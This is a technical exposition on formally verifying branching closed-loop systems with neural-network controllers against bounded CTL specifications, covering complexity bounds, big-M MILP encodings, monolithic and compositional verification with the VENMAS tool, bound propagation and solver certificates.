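For the lower bound, Akintunde and colleagues adapt a proof about single networks by Katz and colleagues. Schilling and Zimmermann note that Sälzer and Lange later had to fix that proof, mainly in how it represents real numbers. The idea is to make a network evaluate a logical formula. Take a list of n clauses such as "x or not y or z", and ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all, which is the standard NP-complete problem. Let the initial states be all assignments of 0 and 1 to the variables, as the model allows. For the clause above, the network computes

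1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. It then adds up the results for all the clauses, and the environment stores the total in the next state. The specification AX¹(total < n − 0.5) holds exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause. One step is therefore enough to make bounded safety coNP-hard.

A system with only two real variables and no branching can present the same difficulty if it runs for many steps. Bazille and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target. One variable stores the running total and the position in the list. The digits of the other record whether to include each number, and the map reads one digit per step. They use only the base-5 digits 1 and 4, again to leave gaps. Their proof is harder than the Turing machine simulation in one respect,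 because most points in the continuous initial region encode no list of decisions, and they have to ensure that these points cannot produce a false solution.

Bounded safety for the whole loop is thus in the same complexity class as checking that a single network has no bad output.

### Alternating quantifiers

When a specification uses E, a certificate that it fails may have to cover all bᵏ paths from a state, so the argument for membership in coNP no longer works.

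Akintunde and colleagues prove that bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard by translating quantified Boolean formulas into it. In these formulas, each variable has a "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) in front, and deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Consider ∀x ∃y with the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y", which together require exactly one of the variables to be true. The formula is true because y can always be the opposite of x. The corresponding closed loop has a state with three numbers, namely x, y and a count of true clauses, all of which start at −1 for "not yet set". It runs for three steps:

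1. The controller selects x, the first unset variable, and the environment sets it to 0 or 1.
2. The controller selects y, and the environment sets it to 0 or 1.
3. The network counts the true clauses, and the environment stores the count.

The specification is AX¹EX¹AX¹(count > 1.5). The first two quantifiers match those of the formula, and the last could equally be E because the third step has only one outcome. For ∃y ∀x, which is false, the controller would select y first and the specification would begin with EX¹AX¹. (The published specification omits the counting step and tests for equality, which the logic does not include. An extra step and a strict inequality repair both.)

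The same construction works for any number of variables. It needs only one initial state, and the state contains only small whole numbers. The hardness therefore comes from alternating A and E along the tree, not from the real-valued state.

The upper bound comes from the MILP method. A single program can express that some initial state violates the specification, but its size may grow exponentially with the step limit. A solution is a certificate of exponential length that a verifier can check in time polynomial in the program's size. Bounded CTL is therefore in coNEXPTIME.

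### The gap between the bounds

These results leave the exact complexity of bounded CTL between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME. In 2023, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues gave the same two bounds for a related problem about the strategies of several agents, and no published proof appears to have closed the gap since.

The obstacle to a PSPACE bound is the initial state. Given an initial state with short numbers, an algorithm can evaluate a bounded CTL formula in polynomial memory by exploring the tree one path at a time, storing only the current path and its place in the formula. It could also try all short initial states in turn, reusing the memory. This would put the problem in PSPACE if every specification that fails did so at some short initial state. This is known for bounded safety, because a violation involves only one path. But a violation of a general formula may involve exponentially many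 paths, and the initial state has to satisfy the constraints from all of them.

A theorem that Bazille and colleagues use suggests that short initial states are enough here too. Suppose a system of linear inequalities in d variables has whole-number coefficients of at most L binary digits. If it has a solution, it has one whose numerators and denominators need at most

(d + 1)L + (2d + 1) log₂(2d + 1)

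binary digits. The number of inequalities does not appear in this bound. In a violating tree, once the linear pieces and the choices are fixed, every later state is a linear function of the initial state. All the constraints then become inequalities on the components of the initial state alone. There may be exponentially many of them, but each concerns a single path of at most k steps, so its coefficients stay short.

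If this argument holds up, bounded CTL is PSPACE-complete. A verifier could then in principle avoid building an exponentially large program, although exploring the tree path by path would still take exponential time in the worst case. The argument still needs a careful proof, including a similar bound for initial sets described with integer variables, and Bazille and colleagues do not consider path quantifiers.

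## One program for the whole problem

Akintunde and colleagues translate a system and its bounded CTL specification into a single MILP, which they call the monolithic encoding. Its variables describe an initial state and the later states that would together violate the specification.

### One ReLU unit

Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit always lies between −2 and 3. Let r be the unit's output, and let δ be a yes/no variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. Four constraints then describe the unit:

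```
r ≥ 0
r ≥ z
r ≤ 3δ
r ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)
```

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ z. Combined with r ≥ z, this gives r = z, and r ≥ 0 then means z cannot be negative. The third constraint becomes r ≤ 3, which has no effect because z never exceeds 3.

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0, and r ≥ z then implies z ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes r ≤ z + 2, which has no effect because z is never below −2. When z = 0, both values of δ give the correct output.

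For general bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, the last two constraints are r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ). This is the big-M method, named after the large constants that switch a constraint off. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes it as the most widely used formulation for ReLU units. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the same constraints for neural controllers in closed loops.

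*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact as long as the bounds are valid. If the bounds are too narrow, the program leaves out real behaviour of the network, and the verifier could pass a faulty system. For example, if the upper bound above were 2 instead of 3, the program would have no solution with z = 2.5.

Bounds that are too wide are still correct, but they slow the solver down. A MILP solver normally starts with a relaxation, in which each yes/no variable may take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the MILP. If its solution contains a fraction where the MILP requires 0 or 1, the solver tries the two values separately and repeats the process in each case. For the unit above, the relaxation allows an output of 1.2 when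 the input is 0, by setting δ to 0.4. With bounds of −20 and 30, it would allow an output of 12. A looser relaxation contains more false solutions, and the solver has to split more cases to exclude them.

Very wide bounds also cause numerical errors. Suppose the bounds are minus and plus one million, and the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as zero. If the input is −5, the correct output is 0, but r ≤ uδ and the other constraints also allow an output of 1. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial, warns against constants that are too large or too small. It notes that many solvers accept indicator constraints, which have the form "if δ = 1, then r = z" and let the solver handle the constants.

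Some units need no yes/no variable. Under the usual rule, given in *EnerGNN* (2026), a unit whose lower bound is at least 0 is always active, so r = z, and a unit whose upper bound is at most 0 is always inactive, so r = 0. Only undecided units, whose bounds lie on both sides of zero, need the variable. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), even powerful commercial solvers generally fail to compute accurate output bounds for networks with hundreds of them.

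### One step of the loop

To encode a whole network, the verifier writes one equation for each weighted sum and adds the ReLU constraints for each hidden unit. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the network's size.

Yes/no variables can also select among the linear cases in the other piecewise-linear parts of the loop. VerticalCAS, for example, picks the advisory with the highest of nine scores. Nine yes/no variables, one per advisory, can represent this choice. They must add up to 1, and if an advisory's variable is 1, its score must be at least as high as each of the others.

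Combining the controller and the environment gives a set of constraints Cᵢ(x, y) for each i from 1 to b. The lists of variables x and y each represent a state, and the constraints have a solution exactly when y is the i-th successor of x. In the earlier one-dimensional system, where the controller cancels positive states and the environment adds ±0.5, C₁(x, y) consists of the ReLU constraints for r = ReLU(x) and the equation y = x − r − 0.5. C₂(x, y) has the same ReLU constraints and the equation y = x − r + 0.5.

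### Rules for formulas

The encoding follows the formula's structure. Each rule gives the condition a state x must meet for the formula to hold there. EXᵏ and AXᵏ need no rules of their own because they are the one-step operators applied k times.

| Formula | Constraints |
|---|---|
| atom | the inequality itself, on the variables x |
| φ ∧ ψ | the constraints for φ and those for ψ, both on x |
| φ ∨ ψ | a yes/no variable δ; if δ = 1, the constraints for φ on x; if δ = 0, those for ψ on x |
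| EX φ | yes/no variables δ₁, …, δ_b that add up to 1; if δᵢ = 1, then Cᵢ(x, y); one copy of the constraints for φ, on y |
| AX φ | C₁(x, y₁), …, C_b(x, y_b); b copies of the constraints for φ, one on each of y₁, …, y_b |

In the rule for "or", setting δ to 1 enforces φ without forbidding ψ, so both may be true.

The rule for EX introduces a single next state y. The solver chooses which of the b successors y is, and φ has to hold only at y. The rule for AX introduces all b successors. Each successor needs its own copy of the constraints for φ because φ may hold at different successors for different reasons. In AX EX goal, for instance, the environment may have to slip left from one successor and right from another to reach the goal.

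Whenever a rule introduces variables, they are new. Two parts of the program therefore share only the variables of the state where they meet, so solutions for the parts combine into a solution for the whole if they agree on that state. Akintunde and colleagues use this to prove that the program for φ has a solution exactly when some state satisfies φ.

### The procedure

A specification has to hold at every initial state, whereas a solver looks for one solution. The verifier therefore encodes the negation of the specification:

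1. Write the set of initial states as a formula. If the only state variable starts between 0 and 1, for example, the formula is x ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ 1.
2. Negate the specification and push the negation down to the atoms, which swaps A and E.
3. Join the two formulas with "and" and encode the result by the rules above.
4. Ask the solver for a solution. Report "not satisfied" if there is one and "satisfied" if there is none.

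In a solution, the values of x give an initial state that violates the specification, the yes/no variables from the EX rule record the environment's choices, and the remaining state variables give the states that follow. If the specification is an E claim, these states form a tree.

The second step requires the atoms of a specification to be strict. It would turn the non-strict atom x ≥ −0.5 into x < −0.5, which solvers do not accept because there is no largest x that satisfies it. Replacing < with ≤ can give a false alarm. In the one-dimensional system, x ≥ −0.5 holds at step 1 on every path, but a solver given x ≤ −0.5 would return the path that reaches exactly −0.5 as a violation.

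The inequalities that define the initial states enter the program without negation, so they must already be non-strict. This is why the model requires a closed set of initial states.

### A worked example

Take the specification AX²(x > −0.75) for the one-dimensional system. Its negation is EX EX (x ≤ −0.75). Call the states at steps 0, 1 and 2 x₀, x₁ and x₂, and let r₀ and r₁ be the ReLU outputs at steps 0 and 1. Because there are only two successors and they differ only in the disturbance, a single yes/no variable per step can replace the two in the general rule. Let p₁ and p₂ be 1 when the disturbance is +0.5 and 0 when it is −0.5, so that the disturbance is p − 0.5. The program is:

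```
Initial state:   0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
First step:      r₀ = x₀
                 x₁ = x₀ − r₀ + p₁ − 0.5
Second step:     r₁ ≥ 0,   r₁ ≥ x₁
                 r₁ ≤ 0.5δ,   r₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5(1 − δ)
                 x₂ = x₁ − r₁ + p₂ − 0.5
Violation:       x₂ ≤ −0.75
```

The unit at the first step is always active because x₀ is never negative. At the second step the state can be −0.5 or 0.5, so the program needs the full big-M constraints with these two numbers as bounds.

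Of the eight combinations of the three yes/no variables, only p₁ = p₂ = δ = 0 satisfies the constraints. It gives x₁ = −0.5, r₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, while x₀ can be any number from 0 to 1. The solver might return x₀ = 0.3, which makes the counterexample the path 0.3, −0.5, −1. If p₁ = 1, then x₁ = 0.5, the controller cancels it, and x₂ is at least −0.5. If p₂ = 1, x₂ cannot be below 0.

Changing the specification to AX²(x > −1.25) changes only the last line, to x₂ ≤ −1.25. This makes the program infeasible, and the solver doesn't need to try any cases because the relaxation is infeasible too. The constraint r₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5(1 − δ) means that x₁ − r₁ is at least −0.5 for any δ between 0 and 1, so x₂ is at least −1.

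An E claim of the same depth, EX²(x > 0.25), gives a larger program. Its negation is AX AX (x ≤ 0.25), so the program contains seven states instead of three: the initial state, both states at step 1 and all four at step 2. It requires all four final states to be at most 0.25. One of them is 0.5, so the program is infeasible and the specification holds.

### Why E claims are larger

The gap widens quickly with depth. Negating a claim that begins with AXᵏ leaves only EX operators, each of which adds one state and one copy of what follows, so the program grows in proportion to k·b. Negating a claim that begins with EXᵏ produces AXᵏ, where each step multiplies the number of copies by b, so the program grows in proportion to k·bᵏ.

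The VerticalCAS experiments by Akintunde and colleagues show the slower growth. Their specification requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds on all paths. The program has 3,190 constraints on 2,996 variables for one step, and 22,116 constraints on 17,951 variables for six. Each extra step adds exactly 2,991 variables. Fixing the pilot's acceleration at every step in advance would remove only three variables per step. This suggests that the tool encodes the controller once per step, although the rule for EX, taken literally, requires encoding it once for each successor.

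An E claim about the same system would require a far larger program. With b = 3 and ten steps, the controller has to act in 29,524 states of the tree. Each of these states adds about 3,000 variables, so the program would have nearly 90 million, compared with about 30,000 for the corresponding A claim.

Many useful specifications mix the two quantifiers. For example, a violation of AGᵏ EF⁴ goal in FrozenLake is a path followed by a full tree of four moves, which has 120 future states. The program needs one such tree for each of the k steps at which the path might end, so its size grows linearly with k but exponentially with the depth of the tree.

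The number of steps to encode also depends on how the designer writes the formula. AGᵏ safe is defined as the conjunction AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe. Encoding it literally requires a separate chain of steps for each conjunct, or 55 steps in total for k = 10. The equivalent nested formula AX(safe ∧ AX(safe ∧ …)) needs only ten.

A program of modest size can still take a very long time to solve. Bounded safety is coNP-complete, and the number of undecided ReLU units usually grows with each step.

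### Computing the bounds

The verifier needs a lower and an upper bound for each variable at each step before it can write the big-M constraints. It computes these bounds step by step, starting from the initial states.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. It computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs, assuming the worst combination. In the one-dimensional system, x₀ and ReLU(x₀) both range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x₀ − ReLU(x₀). The true value is always 0 because the two terms are equal, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they varied independently.

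Symbolic propagation keeps a formula for each quantity as well as a range. Since x₀ is never negative, the method represents ReLU(x₀) as x₀, and the terms in the difference cancel. An undecided unit has no single linear formula, so the method bounds its output between two linear formulas. For example, if an input z ranges from −2 to 3, ReLU(z) lies between 0.6z and 0.6z + 1.2. The difference z − ReLU(z) then lies between 0.4z − 1.2 and 0.4z, so it is between −2 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic would give −5 to 3, while the true range is −2 to 0.

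Repeating both methods for two steps of the one-dimensional system, and starting afresh from the computed range at each step, gives these bounds:

| State | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic propagation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x₂ | −3.5 to 2 | −1 to 0.75 | −1 to 0.5 |

The symbolic bounds already prove AX²(x > −1.25) without a solver, since x₂ cannot be below −1. The interval bounds do not.

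Akintunde and colleagues compute bounds symbolically inside the neural networks and use interval arithmetic for all other variables. They note that their earlier tool for deterministic loops did neither. In the one-dimensional system, the environment performs the subtraction, so their combination would produce the wider bounds in the table. A verifier that also carried the symbolic formulas through the environment's equations would avoid this.

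Branching widens the bounds even when the method for each step is perfect. In the EX rule, y stands for whichever successor the solver chooses, so the bounds on y must cover every successor. The two states at step 1 are −0.5 and 0.5. The next ReLU unit is inactive at −0.5 and active at 0.5, but the merged range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains zero, so the unit is undecided and the program above needed the variable δ. The AX rule gives each successor its own variables, so the E claim in the worked example needs no yes/no variables.

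Merging is worse when the state consists of zeros and ones. A FrozenLake player on tile 5 who walks down ends up on tile 4, 6 or 8. The merged bounds allow the state component for each of these tiles to be anything from 0 to 1, which includes a player on all three tiles at once and a player on none. The bounds widen further when the verifier propagates them through the controller.

Merged bounds weaken the relaxation, so the solver has more cases to try. The verdict stays correct because the program still contains the yes/no variables for the environment's choice, which exclude the impossible states.

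### Can the answer be trusted?

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic. Akintunde and colleagues ran their experiments in double precision with Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the solver accepted solutions that violated a constraint by up to that amount. They relied on Gurobi to handle any other numerical issues.

One possible result is a false counterexample. In the one-dimensional system, AX²(x > −1.0000005) is true because x₂ is never below −1. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a solver would accept x₂ = −1 as a solution of x₂ ≤ −1.0000005 and report a violation. Such errors are easy to catch because, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes, one can run a reported violation through the network to see whether it is real. For a closed loop, this means replaying the path.

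Replaying a published VerticalCAS counterexample reveals a small discrepancy. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared, for three seconds. Akintunde and colleagues report a final relative height of −97.719 feet. By their equations of motion, the relative height rises by 31.275 feet, so even the closest allowed start, at −129, leads to −97.725. The difference of 0.006 feet is much larger than the solver's tolerance, and its cause is unclear. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict, since both heights are well inside the unsafe region.

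A false "satisfied" is more serious because there is no path to replay. To check that a program has no solution, one needs a proof. For linear constraints without yes/no variables, such a proof always exists in a simple form: a list of non-negative multipliers for the inequalities, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. This fact is known as Farkas' lemma. For AX²(x > −1.25), the violation x₂ ≤ −1.25 and the equation for x₂ together give

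x₁ − r₁ + p₂ ≤ −0.75.

Adding the ReLU constraint r₁ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5δ gives p₂ + 0.5δ ≤ −0.25, which is impossible because neither p₂ nor δ can be negative. Anyone can check this derivation with exact fractions, regardless of how the solver found it.

When the solver has to split cases, the proof becomes a tree with one list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Marabou, a verifier for single networks, can produce such trees. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a verifier built for speed is too complex to prove correct, but a small program that checks its proofs can be proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, the first for neural network verification. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025)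 proposes the first method for producing proofs when the verifier uses abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one that over-approximates it.

General MILP solvers have also begun to offer proofs. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a new mode of the open-source solver SCIP that solves MILPs with rational coefficients exactly, with no tolerances. It can write a certificate whose steps are sums of inequalities, roundings and case distinctions, and a formally verified checker exists for the format. The certificate does not cover presolving, the simplifications SCIP makes before the search. On a standard set of MILP benchmarks with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs, compared with 342 for the default mode, and took roughly ten times as long. For programs as large as those generated for VerticalCAS, this slowdown could easily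 make an already slow verification impossible.

The certificates can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used SCIP on a combinatorics problem for which an earlier team had estimated that a single sequential run would produce a certificate of more than a terabyte. Splitting the problem into 38 parts produced certificates that a checker could handle, although writing them roughly doubled the computing time. The certificates cover each part but do not prove that the parts make up the whole problem.

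A certificate of infeasibility also does not show that the MILP represents the system correctly. If rounding made one of the precomputed bounds slightly too tight, a solver could give a valid proof of infeasibility for a MILP that misrepresents the system. The verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

The proof still concerns a real-valued network, while the aircraft runs floating-point code. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that results from exact MILP solvers hold only for an exact implementation of the network, which common deep learning libraries do not provide. Verifying the code directly is currently difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compared eight software verifiers, and the most successful configuration answered 375 of 912 tasks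 correctly and 69 incorrectly.

Proving a larger separation than required, such as 101 feet when the requirement is 100, can absorb part of this difference. But it isn't enough for a controller such as VerticalCAS, because a tiny rounding error can change which advisory scores highest, and a different advisory changes the path by much more than the rounding error. The encoding could allow for this by letting the controller issue any advisory whose score is within a small tolerance of the highest. If the tolerance exceeds the largest possible rounding error in the difference between two scores, a "satisfied" verdict would cover whichever advisory the real code picks.

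## Many smaller programs solved separately

The monolithic encoding leaves every choice to the solver, including which part of an "or" to make true and how the environment responds at each step. Akintunde and colleagues also propose a compositional encoding, in which the verifier enumerates these choices and writes a separate MILP for each combination. The solver then handles only the choices left within each program, such as which ReLU units are active. The programs are independent, so several processors can solve them in parallel, and one feasible program is enough to refute the specification.

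### Building the set of programs

As before, the verifier negates the specification, joins the negation with the description of the initial states and applies one rule per operator. Each rule now produces a set of programs. In the table, p and q are the numbers of programs for φ and ψ, and Cᵢ(x, y) again stands for the constraints that make y the i-th successor of x.

| Formula | Programs for a state x | Number |
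|---|---|---|
| atom | one program, containing the inequality on x | 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | all programs for φ and all programs for ψ | p + q |
| φ ∧ ψ | every program for φ combined with every program for ψ | p · q |
| EX φ | for each i from 1 to b, every program for φ on y combined with Cᵢ(x, y) | b · p |
| AX φ | C₁(x, y₁), …, C_b(x, y_b), combined with one program for φ on each of y₁, …, y_b, in every possible selection | pᵇ |

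Combining programs means putting all their constraints into one program. For example, (α₁ ∨ α₂) ∧ (β₁ ∨ β₂) gives four programs, each with one α inequality and one β inequality.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that a state satisfies a formula exactly when at least one program in the set has a solution with that state as x. If a state satisfies the formula, each "or" has a true part and each EX has a suitable successor, and these choices determine a feasible program. Conversely, a solution to any one program is enough to make the formula true. The negated specification therefore holds at some initial state exactly when at least one program is feasible, and the system satisfies the original specification if all the programs are infeasible.

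The rule for AX has to combine programs because all the successors come from the same state. Suppose b = 2 and the negated specification is AX EX unsafe. Suppose the first successor can move to an unsafe state only if x < 0.4, and the second only if x > 0.6. Separate checks would find a solution for each successor, but no single x works for both. The combined programs are correctly infeasible because they all share x.

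### Counting the programs

An atom has one program, and each EX multiplies the number of programs by b, so EXᵏ in front of an atom gives bᵏ programs, one for each path of k steps. With three responses and ten steps, that is 59,049 programs. For AG¹⁰ safe, where "safe" is a single inequality, the verifier also needs a program for every shorter path, for a total of 88,572. Writing the formula in nested form shortens the monolithic program considerably but does not change this total.

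AXᵏ in front of an atom gives just one program, because 1ᵇ = 1. This program contains the whole tree and is the same as the monolithic one. The compositional encoding is therefore identical to the monolithic encoding for a plain E claim such as EX²(x > 0.25), whose negation contains only AX.

The number of programs grows fastest when AX stands outside EX. AXʲ EXᵏ in front of an atom gives b to the power k·bʲ programs, so the exponent itself grows exponentially with j. Akintunde and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the temporal depth, which is correct for a chain of EX operators but not for this case. Take the specification EX² AX² safe with b = 3. Its negation, AX² EX² unsafe, has nine states at the second step, and the environment makes two further choices from each of them. The monolithic program has 30 future states and 18 three-way choices. The compositional encoding would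 need one program for each of the 3¹⁸ combinations of those choices, about 387 million in total.

The programs may also be only slightly smaller than the monolithic one. For six steps of VerticalCAS, Akintunde and colleagues report that the largest of the 729 programs had 21,198 constraints and 17,933 variables, compared with 22,116 and 17,951 in the monolithic program. Nearly all of these constraints and variables describe the controller. Splitting helps more by letting the verifier compute narrower state bounds once it knows how the environment responds.

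### Four programs for the one-dimensional system

The specification AX²(x > −0.75) for the earlier one-dimensional system shows this well. Its negation, EX EX (x ≤ −0.75), has four programs, one for each pair of disturbances. Symbolic bound propagation, carried through the environment's equation, gives a single value for each state after the start:

| Disturbances | x₁ | x₂ | Can x₂ be −0.75 or less? |
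|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| +0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | yes |

The bounds contradict the final inequality in the first three programs, so the verifier can discard them without calling a solver. In the fourth, the second ReLU unit receives −0.5 and is certainly inactive, so the program needs no yes/no variables and is an ordinary linear program. Its solutions are the same counterexamples the monolithic program gave, such as the path 0.3, −0.5, −1.

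Splitting settled the second unit, which the merged bounds left undecided in the monolithic program. But splitting doesn't help if the bounds are poor for other reasons. If the verifier used interval arithmetic for the subtraction x − ReLU(x), the bounds on x₂ would include values below −0.75 in all four programs, and the verifier couldn't discard any of them.

EX¹AX¹(x > −0.75) illustrates the rule for AX. Its negation is AX EX (x ≤ −0.75), so both states at step 1 must have a successor at or below −0.75. There are again four programs, each selecting one successor of 0.5 and one of −0.5. Both successors of 0.5, which are 0.5 and −0.5, are above −0.75, so every program contains a contradiction and the specification holds.

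### How VENMAS runs the search

The researchers implemented both encodings in a Python tool that passes the resulting programs to Gurobi. They first called the tool NANESVerify and later VENMAS. Imperial College London offers the source code as VenMAS-ND. The user supplies the system and the specification, and chooses the monolithic or the compositional procedure.

A direct implementation of the compositional procedure would build the whole set of programs, then solve them one after another until it found a feasible one. This takes exponential memory, and solving cannot start until the set is complete. For the experiments in the journal article, VENMAS therefore generates programs one at a time. It works depth-first, following one response at every step until it reaches the end of a path, then going back to the last choice and trying the next response. It adds each finished program to a queue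 as a job.

Worker processes take jobs from the queue and solve them while VENMAS generates more. Sequential mode uses one worker, and parallel mode uses eight by default. The search ends when a worker finds a feasible program, all programs are found infeasible, or time runs out.

Before creating a job, VENMAS compares the state bounds with the atoms of the negated specification. If the bounds contradict an atom that the program requires, the program is infeasible and VENMAS skips it.

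The VerticalCAS counterexample from the previous section illustrates how much work this can save. In it, a descending aircraft is within 100 feet of the intruder's height after three seconds. Suppose the system issues the same climb advisory at every step, and the pilot chooses one of the three possible accelerations each time. By the equations of motion, three accelerations of g/4 give a relative height between −101.7 and −97.7 feet, which overlaps the unsafe region. Three accelerations of g/3 give a height between −113.8 and −109.8 feet, which doesn't, so VENMAS would skip that program. Only four of the 27 possible paths overlap the unsafe region. A single set of bounds covering all 27 paths would run from −113.8 to −97.7 feet and could not rule out any of them.

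Narrow bounds also make the remaining programs smaller. VENMAS includes each of the nine VerticalCAS networks only if the bounds allow that network's advisory. Knowing the pilot's acceleration can exclude some advisories.

VENMAS encodes an "or" between two atoms with a yes/no variable, as in the monolithic encoding, instead of following the compositional rules. In FrozenLake, for example, "unsafe" means being on tile 3 or tile 7, the two holes. Using a separate program for each hole would double the number of programs, while a solver can easily handle one more variable.

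Skipping a program saves the time needed to solve it, but VENMAS still has to follow the path and compute its bounds. For a claim about the state at step ten, the only atoms apply at the end of the path, so VENMAS has to visit the whole tree even if it skips all 59,049 programs. Extra workers don't help in that case, because the queue stays empty.

Parallel search helps most when many programs need a solver and all or nearly all of them are infeasible. Even then, eight workers can make the search at most eight times faster, while two more steps with b = 3 produce nine times as many programs. When the specification fails, the order of the search matters more. In the 2020 VerticalCAS experiments, Akintunde and colleagues observed that the first program was feasible in these cases, so the sequential version stopped at once. The first path presumably uses the lowest acceleration throughout, which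 is the worst response for an aircraft that has to stop descending.

### Specifications with "on some path"

The version of VENMAS used for the journal experiments accepts only part of bounded CTL in compositional mode. After negation, a formula may contain EX, "or" anywhere, and "and" only between atoms, but no AX. Each program then describes a single path, so it is simple to generate the programs one by one.

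Since negation turns EX into AX, the original specification cannot contain any E operator. This excludes specifications such as EFᵏ recovered and AGᵏ EF⁴ recovered. The monolithic mode still covers the full logic.

The limit on "and" also seems to exclude some claims about all paths. The negation of AF² recovered is EX(¬recovered ∧ EX ¬recovered), where ¬ means "not". This uses "and" to join an inequality to another EX formula. Adding support for such claims should be easy, because each path would only need an inequality at every step. The number of programs would remain bᵏ.

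The remaining specifications are all linear-time. EX(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to EX φ ∨ EX ψ, so one can rewrite any accepted negated formula as a list of alternatives, each requiring some path to satisfy certain inequalities at one particular step. The original specification excludes these violations on each path separately, which LTL can also express. The compositional experiments in the journal article therefore test the method on branching systems, but not on specifications that need branching-time logic.

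### Comparison with bounded model checking

Akintunde and colleagues compare their search for shallow bugs with bounded model checking, an older method for finite-state systems. A bounded model checker looks for a violation within k steps by writing a formula over true/false variables and passing it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains that a typical run starts with a bound of 0 and increases it until the checker finds a witness.

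Both methods search for evidence that the negated specification is true, and both can stop early. The restriction to EX also has a parallel in the survey *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007), which applies bounded model checking to the existential fragment of a branching-time logic because a limited part of the model can be enough to show that an "on some path" formula is true.

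Bounded model checking is closer to the monolithic encoding in that a single formula represents all paths up to the bound and the SAT solver selects among them. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* states that most such encodings produce minimal counterexamples. A compositional search for a violation of AG¹⁰ safe does not guarantee this, because it works depth-first and may find a ten-step violation after the environment's first response before it examines a one-step violation after the second. An engineer who wants the shortest counterexample can check one step, then two, and so on.

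The methods also differ in what a failed search proves. Bounded model checking usually starts from a specification without a step limit, so finding no violation within k steps does not rule out a violation at a later step. In bounded CTL, the limit is part of the specification, so the specification holds if all the programs are infeasible.

### Comparison with the solver's own case splitting

A MILP solver also splits a problem into cases when a relaxation gives fractional values to yes/no variables, a procedure called branch-and-bound. The compositional encoding fixes the environment's choices before the solver starts, whereas branch-and-bound can split on any yes/no variable and drops a case as soon as its relaxation is infeasible.

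The solver may therefore avoid checking many cases individually. The monolithic program for AX²(x > −1.25) has an infeasible relaxation, which rules out all four pairs of disturbances at once. The compositional procedure must examine each pair, although here it can discard all four using their bounds. With ten steps and three responses at each step, one infeasible relaxation could replace up to 59,049 separate checks.

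However, the solver works with constants that the verifier computed before any choice was made. Suppose the verifier used interval arithmetic in the one-dimensional example and got bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 for x₁. When the solver fixes the first disturbance at −0.5, the state is exactly −0.5 and the ReLU output should be 0. But the constraints are still r₁ ≤ 1.5δ and r₁ ≤ −0.5 + 1.5(1 − δ), so with δ = 1/3 the relaxation allows an output of 0.5. A compositional verifier that computes exact bounds after fixing the disturbance replaces the unit with r₁ = 0. Solvers do tighten bounds during their search, but usually with general methods for linear constraints that don't use the network's structure.

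*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* keeps a single program for each basic formula and reduces the solver's work by first propagating bounds through all the time steps. The verifier uses these bounds to determine, where possible, whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive. In the paper's example, one unit of a recurrent network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs are between 0 and 1. The sum is never negative, so the verifier replaces the unit with x₁ + x₂. It is then easy to show that the network's output is 0 at every step, which proves an upper limit of 2 at step three. Bound propagation alone could only show that the output is at most 3. The researchers call this adaptive splitting, although it removes cases without creating additional programs.

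A verifier could also split only the first few steps. With b = 3, fixing the environment's first two responses gives nine programs, about as many as VENMAS has workers, and each would start its remaining steps from narrower bounds. The solver would choose the later responses, so longer paths would not add programs.

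## Measured trade-offs between one program and many

For their 2022 journal article, Akintunde and colleagues timed both encodings on FrozenLake and VerticalCAS. Solving many small programs was far faster on FrozenLake, while solving a single program was usually faster on VerticalCAS. All runs used the same desktop computer (4.2 GHz Intel Core i7-7700K, 16 GB of memory) and had a one-hour time limit.

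### FrozenLake

The FrozenLake controller is a network with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. The table gives the time in seconds that VENMAS took to prove that the player avoids both holes for k steps.

| k | One program | Many programs, one worker | Many programs, eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 9.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
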